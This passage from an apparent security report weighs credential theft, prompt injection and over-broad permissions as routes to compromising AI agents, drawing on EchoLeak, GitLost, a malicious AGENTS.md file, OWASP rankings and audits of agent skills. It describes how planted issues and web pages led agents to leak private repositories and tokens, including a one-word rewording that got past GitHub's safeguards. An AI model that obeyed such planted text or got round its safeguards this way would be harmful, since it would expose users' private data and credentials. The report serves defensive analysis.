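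A more ambitious design divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and plans the steps, while the other reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. A stranger's email then can't add a step to the plan, but it can still supply false information for a step the user wanted, such as the wrong account number for a payment. The design also works poorly for some tasks. For example, an agent that fixes bugs often can't plan its work until it has read the bug report.

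By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, and a user who read every request carefully could have stopped the GitHub attack. But Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking, which is understandable because an agent that asks permission dozens of times an hour saves little work. Confirmation also covers only the actions that the program asks the user to approve, and in EchoLeak the data left when an image loaded, without any such request.

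### Few known victims

Those who hold the credential view can point to Drift, where hundreds of organisations may have lost data. EchoLeak and the GitHub demonstration have no known victims, and sceptics can reasonably ask why, if injection is so easy. Those who hold the injection view reply that attackers have already started using it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against agents. These reports are evidence of attempts and preparation, but they don't establish that anyone lost money.

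Forever Security, another security company, says it found an attack on a customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Coding agents look for instructions in files with this name, and this one contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens. The company stopped the attack before it did any significant damage, then reproduced it with Codex and Claude Code. It couldn't determine how the file reached the computer, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it. If the account is right, this was a real attempt that came close to success. It would also have ended in stolen credentials, so it could count as evidence for either view.

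Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning (malicious instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the agent skills it flagged as suspicious. This suggests that some publishers of malicious components now rely on instructions as well as code. The figures don't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions.

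Demonstrations also have some value as warnings. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, and agents' memories. When researchers break a product already in use, a criminal could have done the same before the fix. EchoLeak, for example, remained possible for at least four months after Aim Labs reported it.

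A criminal who hijacked an agent through prompt injection might have escaped notice, because the logs would show only the agent using permitted tools to open files it is allowed to read. But a thief with a valid token is also hard to notice, so the possibility of undetected attacks doesn't favour either view.

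## The case that excessive permissions matter most

The credential and injection views are both about how an attacker gets in. A third view is that what the agent is allowed to do matters more. In Ana's case, a narrower token would have protected the payment code from both attacks.

People who hold this view also argue that defenders can control permissions but can't control models. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells sign-in software, told ReversingLabs that someone can always fool a model, but that fixed rules can limit what a fooled model may do. Tests of other defences support him. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes how 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). By adjusting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of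 the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most programs have ambient authority, meaning they inherit all the rights of the account they run under. To open a file, a program gives the operating system the file's name, and the system checks whether the account may open it. The program doesn't have to show that its current task requires the file.

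A flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, shows the danger. According to GitGuardian, Wiz disclosed in June 2026 that its code editor extension started any MCP server listed in a project's configuration file without asking the developer. A malicious project could therefore launch an attacker's program, which inherited the developer's Amazon cloud credentials. In Wiz's demonstration, the program used them to look up the developer's cloud account and role, then sent the results to an outside server. The attacker started without a credential and didn't need to fool a model. Amazon has since fixed how the extension asks for consent.

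A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the computer could run, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the company let it write to any file there. The folder also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

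Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had permissions from the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the folder, but had no way to specify which it was using. His solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, so someone without one for the billing file couldn't direct the output there.

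Ana's agent is also a confused deputy, because the stranger can't read the payment repository but the agent can. Hardy's solution is harder to apply here. The compiler's programmers knew which part of their code wrote the debugging output and which wrote the statistics, but a model reads Ana's request and the stranger's paragraph together, so the program around it can't reliably tell which of them led to a tool call. Ana can still give the agent access to only the repository it needs that morning.

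### Removing one power from Ana's agent

Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) covers data theft but not other harms, such as deleted files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of them. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in any one session, unless a person or some other reliable check approves the agent's actions. The three properties are exposure to untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change state (for example, by deleting a file or altering code) or communicate externally.

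Ana's agent has all three. It reads strangers' bug reports, can open every company repository, and can post comments and change code. The table shows what an attacker could still do if Ana removed one of these powers, by narrowing the token itself where possible.

| Power removed | Planted issue: steal payment code | Planted issue: sabotage code | Copied token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible in every repository | Read and alter every repository |
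| Reading strangers' reports | Blocked if no other outside text reaches the agent | Blocked on the same condition | Read and alter every repository |
| Access to private repositories | Blocked | Possible in the public repository | Alter the public repository |
| Posting and changing code | Blocked if the agent can't send data out another way | Blocked | Read every repository |

Keeping strangers' reports away from the agent doesn't protect against a copied token, because a thief can use the token without going through the agent. Limiting the token's own permissions restricts anyone who holds it. If Ana instead removed the agent's tools for changing code but left the token unchanged, a thief could still use the token to rewrite every repository.

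Meta expects injection to have "no meaningful impact" on an agent without sensitive access, such as one in a test environment. Ana's agent would still be dangerous with access only to the public repository, because a planted issue could make it add malicious code that other people download. Ana could avoid this by treating the public repository as a sensitive system, so the rule's protection depends on what the developer considers sensitive.

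Cutting off an agent's communication with the outside is also harder than it looks, because data can leave through an image URL, as in EchoLeak. A coding agent that runs commands can usually make web requests even if it can't post comments.

### GitLost

The attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows mentioned earlier is called GitLost. Noma Labs, the research arm of Noma Security, disclosed it on 7 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Developers write these workflows as plain text instructions, which GitHub converts into automated jobs for an agent to carry out. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue.

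The workflow could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers wrote a plausible issue on a public repository that asked the agent to fetch information from elsewhere in the organisation. GitGuardian reports that the researchers tried several wordings and found that adding the word "Additionally" was enough to get past GitHub's safeguards. The agent then fetched a private repository's README, which describes the project, and posted its contents in a public comment.

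Injection started the attack, and the workflow's access determined what it could expose. If the workflow had been able to read only the public repository, the issue might still have hijacked the agent, but the agent would have had no private file to post. If the safeguards had worked, the broad access would have done no harm on that occasion. The leak required both faults, so GitLost isn't evidence that either one mattered more.

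The case shows that an organisation can fix excessive permissions more reliably than the injection flaw. It can narrow a workflow's access, but The Next Web's *GitLost* reports Noma's view that no code change can fix the injection flaw. This kind of access is common in automated build systems. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in these systems, notes that their agents inherit a repository token from the workflow and can run commands and post public comments, while reading text from strangers.

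### Permissions that nobody uses

Most permissions appear to go unused, which should make them easier to narrow. Curity cites the Least Privilege Research Report 2026, which analysed more than 3 billion permissions and found that, on average, people or programs had used only 4% of them in the previous 90 days. Nearly one in three permissions allowed the holder to modify or delete sensitive data. If both figures describe the same permissions, more than a quarter of them were dangerous and unused.

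The study covered permissions across whole businesses and didn't measure agents separately. Curity links the findings to agents by arguing that agents usually inherit the permissions of the people they work for. An employee may never notice that they can delete the customer database, but an agent that inherits this permission might use it by mistake or on a stranger's instructions.

The 4% figure probably overstates how much access a company could safely remove. Ninety days is too short to include a yearly audit or a rare emergency repair. A simple count also treats the right to read a lunch menu the same as the right to delete payroll records. Even so, a company could probably remove a lot of access without interfering with anyone's work.

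### Which side over-broad permissions belong to

Sources disagree about whether overly broad permissions count as credential mismanagement. Ganesan includes them among the weaknesses of agent credentials. OWASP's ranking for applications built on language models lists excessive agency separately, and that category rose to third place in 2026. Reports also classify GitLost differently. SiliconANGLE describes it as a prompt injection vulnerability, Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts the misconfiguration in its headline, and GitGuardian presents it as an example of excessive permissions.

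Both classifications are reasonable. Ana chose her token's access when she created it, so making it too broad was a mistake in managing a credential. But a developer might give an agent a tool it never needs, such as one for deleting databases, and handling keys more carefully wouldn't fix that.

The choice can change which side looks larger. In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks on agents, stolen or leaked credentials started 35, injected text started 45, and malware started 20. Over-broad permissions made the damage much worse in 20 of the credential attacks, 30 of the injection attacks and 10 of the malware attacks.

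| How the analyst classifies the 100 invented attacks | Credentials | Injection | Permissions | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By how the attack started | 35 | 45 | – | 20 |
| By what made it serious, with permissions counted as credentials | 75 | 15 | – | 10 |
| By what made it serious, with permissions counted separately | 15 | 15 | 60 | 10 |

All three counts cover the same attacks, yet injection leads on the first, credentials lead by five to one on the second, and the two tie on the third. An attacker can't get in through an over-broad permission alone and still has to steal a credential, hijack the agent or find another route. A comparison of how attacks start should therefore leave permissions out of the credential total. Permissions belong in a comparison of what makes attacks serious, because excessive ones worsen both credential thefts and injections.

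In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) similarly classifies seven of the 11 cases in *Agents of Chaos* as failures of identity or authorization. For that study, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email, files and command-line access. In several of the seven cases, someone other than the agent's owner persuaded it to act, which another analyst might call prompt injection. Kodathala's classification favours the solution *aiAuthZ* proposes, a program that checks who is making a request and what they are allowed to do.

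### What narrow permissions leave open

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires, but an attacker can still misuse that access. An assistant that answers email has to read the inbox and send messages, and Willison gives the example of a planted email asking it to forward the user's password resets to a stranger. EchoLeak similarly misused access that Copilot needed to search the user's email and documents. A narrower permission might have protected some of those files, but not the ones Copilot needed to answer the user's question.

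Meta applies its rule to an email assistant of this kind. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, lose access to private data, or need a person's approval before sending messages to untrusted recipients. Each option makes the assistant less useful. Meta acknowledges that some useful agents don't fit the rule, such as those that work in the background with nobody available to approve each step. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

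Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to restricting agents at all. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restrictions can make a company's system less capable and less secure. The article gives no measurements to support this. An agent free to repair its safeguards could also follow an injected instruction to remove them.

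### Authorization outside the agent

Many agents check permissions within their own program, where an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to change the rules. Kodathala's aiAuthZ moves the check to a gateway on a separate machine:

1. The user sends a message with a signature made from a secret key, which lets the gateway confirm who sent it.
2. The agent's model reads the message and writes a tool call.
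3. The gateway checks whether that user may use the tool, and whether the rules allow the particular file, web address or recipient.
4. If the call passes, the gateway can also act as a credential broker, attaching the key and forwarding the call.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. Each model faced each attack five times, and one attempt at the dangerous action counted as a failure. The 14 models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model. Kodathala concedes that this was bound to happen, because the rules barred the supposed attacker from using the tools in question. More usefully, the test showed that the protection didn't depend on which model the agent used.

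A second test used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt injection tests. The planted text reached the agent while it was working for a genuine user, so checking the user's identity couldn't help. The gateway relied on a list of approved payees and limits on other actions, and it blocked all seven harmful calls that the two models made. Neither model had completed an attack even without the gateway, so the test could show little improvement.

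The same rules reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models, because the gateway blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The exact percentage means little because it depends on that single payment, but a list that blocks payments to a thief's new account also blocks legitimate payments to new payees, such as a plumber.

The planted issue would still be a problem for Ana, because the gateway would treat her agent's requests as hers. The gateway would need a rule that kept this agent out of the payment repository. Calls that the rules allow individually could also be harmful together.

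The gateway can't control actions that don't pass through it. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in command, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala also didn't compare aiAuthZ directly with CaMeL or Progent, which enforce rules within the agent's own process, so it is unclear how much protection comes from moving the check to another machine and how much from the rules themselves.

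## What the OWASP rankings measure

OWASP publishes three top-ten lists that bear on AI agents, and they differ on whether credential mismanagement or prompt injection ranks higher. The list for MCP ranks token mismanagement first and prompt injection sixth. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications ranks goal hijack first and identity and privilege abuse third. In a goal hijack, an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models (LLMs), ranks prompt injection first.

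The lists cover different systems, and OWASP settled their orders in different ways.

| List | What it covers | How OWASP set the order | Highest credential entry | Highest injection entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Top 10 (beta) | Systems that connect through MCP | Drafting and community review | 1st, token mismanagement | 3rd, tool poisoning; 6th, prompt injection |
| Agentic Applications (December 2025) | Agents that act through tools | Expert judgement | 3rd, identity and privilege abuse | 1st, goal hijack |
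| LLM Applications (August 2026) | Applications that contain a model | Votes (75%) and incident records (25%) | No separate entry | 1st, prompt injection |

### What each list ranks

OWASP's list of MCP risks ranks token mismanagement first. A high ranking was likely, because an MCP server often holds the key to the service behind it. OWASP's description of the list gives no vote, incident count or severity score to justify the order, so the ranking reflects what the drafters thought deserved the most attention. The list is still in beta, and the order could change before the final release.

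The order also depends on how OWASP divided up the risks. Under this report's definition, credential mismanagement takes the top two places, because the second entry, scope creep, covers permissions that grow over time. Manipulated text also appears under more than one heading, since tool poisoning, in third place, includes feeding a model misleading context through its tools. If OWASP merged tool poisoning with prompt injection, the combined entry would probably rank third or higher, even without new evidence about attacks.

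The Agentic list came out in December 2025. More than 100 experts helped develop it, according to AI Era's *OWASP*, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes it as a ranking of the most critical risks. How critical a risk is usually depends on both how likely it is and how much damage it would do. A rare but severe risk could therefore rank next to a common but minor one, so goal hijack's first place doesn't mean it is the most common way to compromise an agent.

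The LLM list is mainly about models used as one component of an application. Its project leads say that once a model becomes an actor, with tools and a memory, the risk belongs on the Agentic list. Ana's agent is clearly an actor. But *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, notes that OWASP added a lot of material on agents to the prompt injection entry in the newest LLM edition.

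One of the attacks in that entry is almost the same as the one on Ana's agent. An attacker plants text in a bug tracker or support ticket, and the model acts "under its own elevated credentials" to do things the attacker couldn't do directly. OWASP cites Invariant Labs for this. The token entry in the MCP list includes prompt injection as a way to steal tokens. The top entries on the two lists therefore overlap, and an attack that used a planted issue to steal a token could fall under either.

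### How OWASP ordered the 2026 LLM list

In earlier editions, OWASP ranked the risks by a vote of hundreds of practitioners on which mattered most. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Project co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to sort the records into categories. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of them, or 86%, and the rest had too little detail.

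The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the records for one-quarter. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads explain that they didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. That was a sensible precaution for a first attempt, but it means the order still mostly reflects opinion.

The vote and the records agreed on some risks and differed widely on others. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells application security tools, gives the main results:

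- Sensitive information disclosure stayed second, and the vote and the records fully agreed on it.
- Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, with support from both.
- Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Voters put it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the records.
- Prompt injection came first in the vote, but would have missed the top ten on the records alone.

Polling voters is useful because they may know about attacks that never become public, but people also tend to worry about the problems they work on. Those who volunteer for a project on language model security probably spend more time on prompt injection than on replacing old tokens, and a panel of identity specialists might have voted differently. Many of the people involved also work for security companies. Wilson, for example, is an executive at Exabeam, and security vendors sponsor the project. There is no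 sign that sponsors influenced the order, and OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors about a month after the list came out.

Some of OWASP's incident records come from vulnerability databases, which list flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry although it has no known victims. Many of OWASP's "incidents" are therefore likely to be exposures or demonstrated attacks, and their number measures how often people report a type of flaw, which may differ from how often attackers use it. Advait Patel, who created a related OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the incident data shows what has caused real-world harm, but that claim is too strong for the database entries.

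The records also include harm that involves no attacker, such as damage from a model confidently giving a wrong answer, which OWASP counts as misinformation. But removing misinformation from the list would raise prompt injection by only one place, so its inclusion can't explain why prompt injection ranked so low in the records.

### Whether the weights could keep injection first

Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's rank in the vote with its rank in the records:

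final score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the records

A lower score means a higher rank. If prompt injection ranked first in the vote and twelfth in the records, it would score 0.75 + 3, or 3.75. A risk that ranked second in both would score 2 and finish ahead of it. Sensitive information disclosure may have been such a risk, since it finished second and its rankings in the vote and the records agreed.

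The result would be the same if injection ranked eleventh, the best rank outside the top ten, instead of twelfth. Its score would still be 3.5. Injection would have to rank fourth or better in the records to beat a risk that was second in both rankings. If excessive agency ranked third in both, it would also beat injection, which would then finish no higher than third.

A plain average works better for misinformation. If it was ninth in the vote and first in the records, it would score 7, and it finished seventh. The match could be a coincidence, because the final order also depends on how the other risks scored. But the records apparently moved misinformation up two places without moving injection down.

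OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks, which could keep injection first. Unlike ranks, scores reflect the size of a lead, so a large lead in the vote can make up for a poor result in the records. For example, if injection received 95 points out of 100 from voters and 10 from the records, while disclosure received 70 from each, injection's weighted score would be 73.75, ahead of disclosure's 70.

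According to ReversingLabs, the project leads said that the quarter-weight can move a risk by one tier when the vote and the records are far apart, but can't rewrite the list. If the top tier includes several risks, injection might have lost ground and still stayed there, and the leads would still have needed a way to order the risks within it.

The leads may also have used their judgement. Invicti writes that injection stayed first mainly because of the "defense effect", OWASP's idea that injection has few recorded incidents because defenders work hard to stop it. If the weights had been enough to keep injection first, OWASP wouldn't have needed this argument to justify its position. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determined every final rank. Both accounts can be true if the leads applied the formula and then used the defense effect to explain the result.

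If the leads kept injection first because they believed in the defence effect, the ranking can't also be cited as evidence for that effect. Even if a formula produced the ranking, three-quarters of the weight came from people who already considered injection the top risk.

### One attack, several entries

A diagram in the 2026 edition sorts the ten risks by their role in an attack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes it as a target with three rings. The outer ring contains the ways in: prompt injection, supply chain attacks, and data and model poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, including excessive agency and hidden context exposure, which is the leaking of instructions and other material that an application gives its model but hides from the user. The centre contains the resulting harm: disclosure of sensitive information, runaway use of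 resources, or misinformation.

The ranking therefore compares causes with their effects. In Invariant Labs' attack on GitHub's MCP server, injected text reached the agent (OWASP's first-ranked risk), the agent's broad access made the attack worse (third), and private data leaked (second). Because all three were part of the same attack, it makes little sense to ask which was most common in that case.

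The boundaries between the rings also aren't strict. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide on a Taiwanese technology forum, Eric (2026) explains that dashed outlines mark the risks that can belong to more than one ring. For example, an attacker who has compromised a tool can use it to attack an agent with excessive agency. According to the diagram's caption, some supply chain attacks cause harm without passing through the middle ring.

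This structure could easily lower the count for injection. Suppose injected text started 300 of 1,000 recorded attacks, and in 270 of those 300 the attacker went on to steal data or make an agent do something harmful. A classifier that gives each record a single label, based on the most visible harm, would file those 270 under disclosure or excessive agency and leave 30 under injection. Injection would then appear to account for 3% of the attacks, even though it started 30% of them.

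A classifier that could give each record several labels would avoid this, as long as the records described how the attacks began. Many vulnerability reports are short, and if the only description is that an assistant "could reveal private files", the classifier may not be able to tell whether the attack began with planted text.

Credentials have no entry of their own on this list. OWASP includes leaked credentials under sensitive information disclosure, alongside personal data and trade secrets. A credential with too many permissions could count as excessive agency. The entry on unbounded consumption mentions stolen credentials as a way to run up someone else's computing bill. Under hidden context exposure, OWASP advises developers not to put tokens in material the model can see, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP.

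So the LLM list can't show that injection matters more than credentials. To compare them, someone would have to recheck the records and count every attack that started with a stolen or leaked credential, whichever entry it came under. Adding up the four entries wouldn't work, because most cases of disclosure or excessive agency may not involve credentials.

The rise of excessive agency is better evidence, because it shows up in both the votes and the records, which have different biases. It supports the view that permissions determine how much damage an attack does. But OWASP's definition also covers harm that agents do after an ambiguous or unexpected model output, so the entry can include accidents such as the Replit deletion.

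### Testing the defence effect

OWASP concludes that the public count of exploits understates the risk of prompt injection because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." The passage appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

We can't tell from the number of successful prompt injections how many were attempted. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in a year and defenders stop all but ten. The public record would show ten successful attacks, just as it would if attackers had tried only 20 times and succeeded half the time. Injection would be a much greater threat with 10,000 attempts, because a small decline in the defences could let hundreds more through.

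Invicti nevertheless writes that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working", but it would presumably have treated high counts as a sign of danger too. If any count supports the same conclusion, that conclusion needs other evidence.

If the defence effect explains the low count of successful injections, well-defended companies should find many blocked injections in their logs. Attacks should succeed more often against products with weaker defences, and successful attacks should increase when attackers find a route that few products guard. Invicti thinks that instructions hidden in images, audio and video are already such a route. If attackers start to use them widely and the number of successful injections barely changes, the defences would be a less likely explanation for the low count.

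Some evidence counts against the simplest version of DCOD's claim that the filters companies have installed explain the low count. The EchoLeak email got past a filter, and attacks tailored to published defences have beaten most of those defences. Ordinary criminals may not bother to tailor their attacks, so filters might still stop many crude attempts. However, Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, successful attacks should be rising unless something else is holding them back.

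Narrow permissions could be keeping some attacks out of the databases, because an owner might never notice that an agent was hijacked if it couldn't reach anything valuable. That would be a real effect of defence, but it would support restricting permissions at least as much as improving protection against injection. It would also fit OWASP's advice to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that "nothing important breaks".

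The low count has other possible explanations:

- Criminals may rarely try injection, because stealing a token or publishing a malicious package already works well enough.
- Victims may not notice an injection.
- The classifiers may have filed many injections under the harm they caused.
- Some injections don't depend on a flaw in a particular product. GitHub's MCP server worked as intended in Invariant Labs' attack, so a database would have no faulty version of the server to list.

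These explanations, which could all be true at once, have different consequences. If few criminals try injection, OWASP has probably ranked it too high as a present danger, although it could become more common. If victims don't notice injections or classifiers mislabel them, the count understates the risk, and good defenses aren't the reason it is low.

OWASP could make the same argument about credentials. Companies pay for software that finds leaked keys, and they replace keys and restrict where each one works. When these measures succeed, as they did for Okta in the Drift theft, there is no theft to report. If a low count for injection understates the danger because defenders prevent many attacks, a low count for stolen tokens might too.

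Defenders' efforts have probably reduced the count for credentials less than the count for injection, because many companies neglect basic defences such as replacing old keys, which is a reason to estimate the reduction separately for each risk. OWASP can't fairly use defenders' efforts to excuse a low count for injection unless it also considers how much they have reduced the other counts.

### Whether vulnerability databases record stolen keys

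Vulnerability databases mostly don't record credential theft. A typical entry names a product, the affected versions and a fix. When a thief copies a user's token from a published folder, there may be no flaw in any product. The code host worked as it should when it accepted a valid token, and the remedy is for the user to revoke the token, which doesn't require a new software release.

The same applies to the Drift theft, which left no faulty version of Drift for a vulnerability database to list. A database of AI harm could include the theft, but its editors might leave it out because its connection to AI is weak. If they included it, a simple count would give a theft that may have affected hundreds of organisations the same weight as a flaw that nobody exploited.

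Databases record some credential problems. The Claude Code flaw that exposed developers' API keys, for example, was a product fault that Anthropic could fix. Software that ships with a built-in password can also get an entry. The databases are therefore much better at recording software that exposes keys than at recording people who leak them or thieves who use them.

Injection has a similar gap, but probably a smaller one. A planted email that hijacks one company's homemade agent is unlikely to appear in a database. But when researchers find that they can hijack a widely used assistant, they can name the product and notify the vendor, and they often want to publish. EchoLeak got its entry that way. The databases in OWASP's collection therefore had a regular way to record demonstrated injections but hardly any way to record thefts of valid tokens. If anything, this should have favoured injection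 over credentials, so injection's low position is harder to attribute to missing records.

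## What audits of agent skills find

Vulnerability databases rarely record leaked keys, but researchers can look for them directly in agent skills. Most skills are public, so a team can download thousands of them, read the instructions and run the code. Teams have published many such audits since January 2026, and their headline figures range from 0.16% to 36.82% of skills. Much of the difference comes from what each team chose to count.

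### A search for leaked credentials

Chen and colleagues looked only for leaked credentials. In February 2026 they copied the catalogue of SkillsMP, a public marketplace with 170,226 skills, and drew a random sample of 17,022. They then narrowed the sample in four steps:

1. They searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of a credential, such as the word "token" or the characters that begin an OpenAI key. They set aside the 8,343 skills that had none.
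2. Software checked how the other skills handled credentials. It kept 3,156 of them, including skills whose code passed a key to a function that prints it or sends it over the internet.
3. They ran these skills with Claude Code in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), using fake credentials that they could trace. Each skill had three ordinary runs and three in which it read content with an injected instruction, such as a web page telling the agent to output the key. They saw signs of a possible leak in 1,427 skills.
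4. Three researchers compared what each skill claimed to do with what it did. They cleared 907 skills that had sent a credential only where their descriptions said they would.

The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. The researchers judged the leaks careless in 437 skills and deliberate in 83. They also counted 1,708 separate issues, since one skill can have several, such as printing a token in three places. Of these issues, 1,371 were in the 437 skills with careless leaks.

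### Keys in debug output

The most common fault was debug output left in published code. Programmers often print a value while testing, then forget to remove the line. This leftover output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in careless skills (73.5%). It affected 352 of the 437 careless skills (81%), or about 2% of all skills in the sample.

Ordinary software usually prints text to a screen or a log file. An agent's program adds printed text to the model's context window, so a forgotten print statement can expose a key to the model.

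One example is google-workspace, a skill that connects an agent to Google's office services. When the user signs in, the skill receives an access token and a refresh token. Its code prints both, and Claude Code captures the output and adds it to the context window. The skill still works, so the user has no reason to suspect a problem. If the agent then reads a web page with a planted instruction to reveal the tokens, the model can copy them from its context. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in their sandbox with an indirect prompt injection.

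Leaks of this kind may be rarer elsewhere. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) looked for them on ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal assistant agent OpenClaw. Software flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the total, because they seemed to print sensitive data. In 433 of these, something that looked like a credential appeared within four lines of the print statement. The researchers checked all 433, and only 22 printed a real secret. The rest printed harmless text, such as a server's address or the name of a credential without its value.

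A sample from another 652 flagged skills suggested that about 11% leaked a secret. That brings the total to about 90 leaking skills, or 0.2% of the marketplace, compared with 2% in Chen and colleagues' sample. The true figure for ClawHub could be higher, because some 1,400 flagged skills remained unsorted. Chen and colleagues also ran their skills, which reveals secrets that appear only at run time. But an automated count can be badly misleading, since only one in 20 of the most suspicious skills on ClawHub had the fault.

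### How usable the leaked credentials are

Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) exploitable, meaning that a credential leaked through at least one channel while the skill ran. In 394 skills the credential appeared in printed output, and in 68 the skill sent it to an attacker's server. A skill could do both. The attacker already has any credential sent to the server, but still has to get one that was only printed out of the agent's context, for example through prompt injection.

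The paper describes the 466 skills as leaking during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with its own sandbox results. Of the 437 careless skills, only 200 leaked repeatedly in ordinary use. The other 237 leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs, and the researchers classified them as vulnerable because they leaked when fed injected text. The study is about credentials, but more than half of the careless skills were counted because of a prompt injection test.

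The 54 skills outside the "exploitable" group had secrets written into their published files but didn't leak them when they ran. These secrets may be easier to steal, because anyone who reads the files can copy them.

In total, 107 skills had secrets written into their code or other files. After Chen and colleagues reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks. A fork is a separate copy of a repository, and deleting a secret from the original doesn't change the copies.

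Malicious code spread in the same way. One skill, bybit-trading, contained a disguised command that downloaded a credential-stealing program. The researchers found the same code in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

### Why the study can't rank the two routes

Of the 520 skills that leaked credentials, 16 (3.1%) did so through injected language alone and 107 through code alone, while 397 involved both instructions and code. The 520 skills were also 3.1% of the whole sample, so the 16 make up only about 0.1% of it.

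Chen and colleagues began by setting aside every skill without signs of a credential, so their 3% figure for prompt injection isn't its share of all skill compromises. They searched the instructions for injection phrases, but only within a few sentences of a word such as "password". A skill that told an agent to delete the user's files and never mentioned a credential would have been excluded at the first step. We can therefore use the study to compare the ways credentials leak, but not to tell whether leaks are more common than injections.

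Audits of skills also miss injections that arrive from elsewhere. Even if every skill on Ana's laptop were clean, her agent might still follow malicious instructions in a stranger's bug report.

### Three audits with a wider search

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for injection and other faults. In December 2025 they collected skills from SkillsMP and another marketplace, skills.rest, and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. They used fixed rules and a security tool to pick out 12,847 suspicious skills, then had a language model judge each one. They reported that 8,126 of the 31,132 skills (26.1%) had at least one vulnerability.

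Prompt injection was the rarest of the four categories, affecting 209 skills (0.7%). Data exfiltration (sending data out without authorisation) affected 13.3%, privilege escalation (gaining more access than the skill's purpose requires) affected 11.8%, and supply chain risks affected 7.4%. In a separate test on 200 skills that experts had labelled by hand, the system found 78% of the injections. If it did equally well on the full collection, including the missed cases would raise the injection rate only to about 0.9%.

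The audit doesn't give a separate rate for credential mismanagement. It counts code that collects keys from environment variables as data exfiltration and code that reads stored tokens as privilege escalation. Both categories also include faults that don't involve credentials. The researchers warn that the 26.1% includes both malware and careless programming. About half of the flagged skills had only minor faults, such as not specifying which version of another program they needed.

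In a follow-up study, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish malicious skills from careless ones. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. Pattern searches found 4,287 candidates, which the researchers ran in a sandbox with fake credentials. They examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The marketplaces removed all 157.

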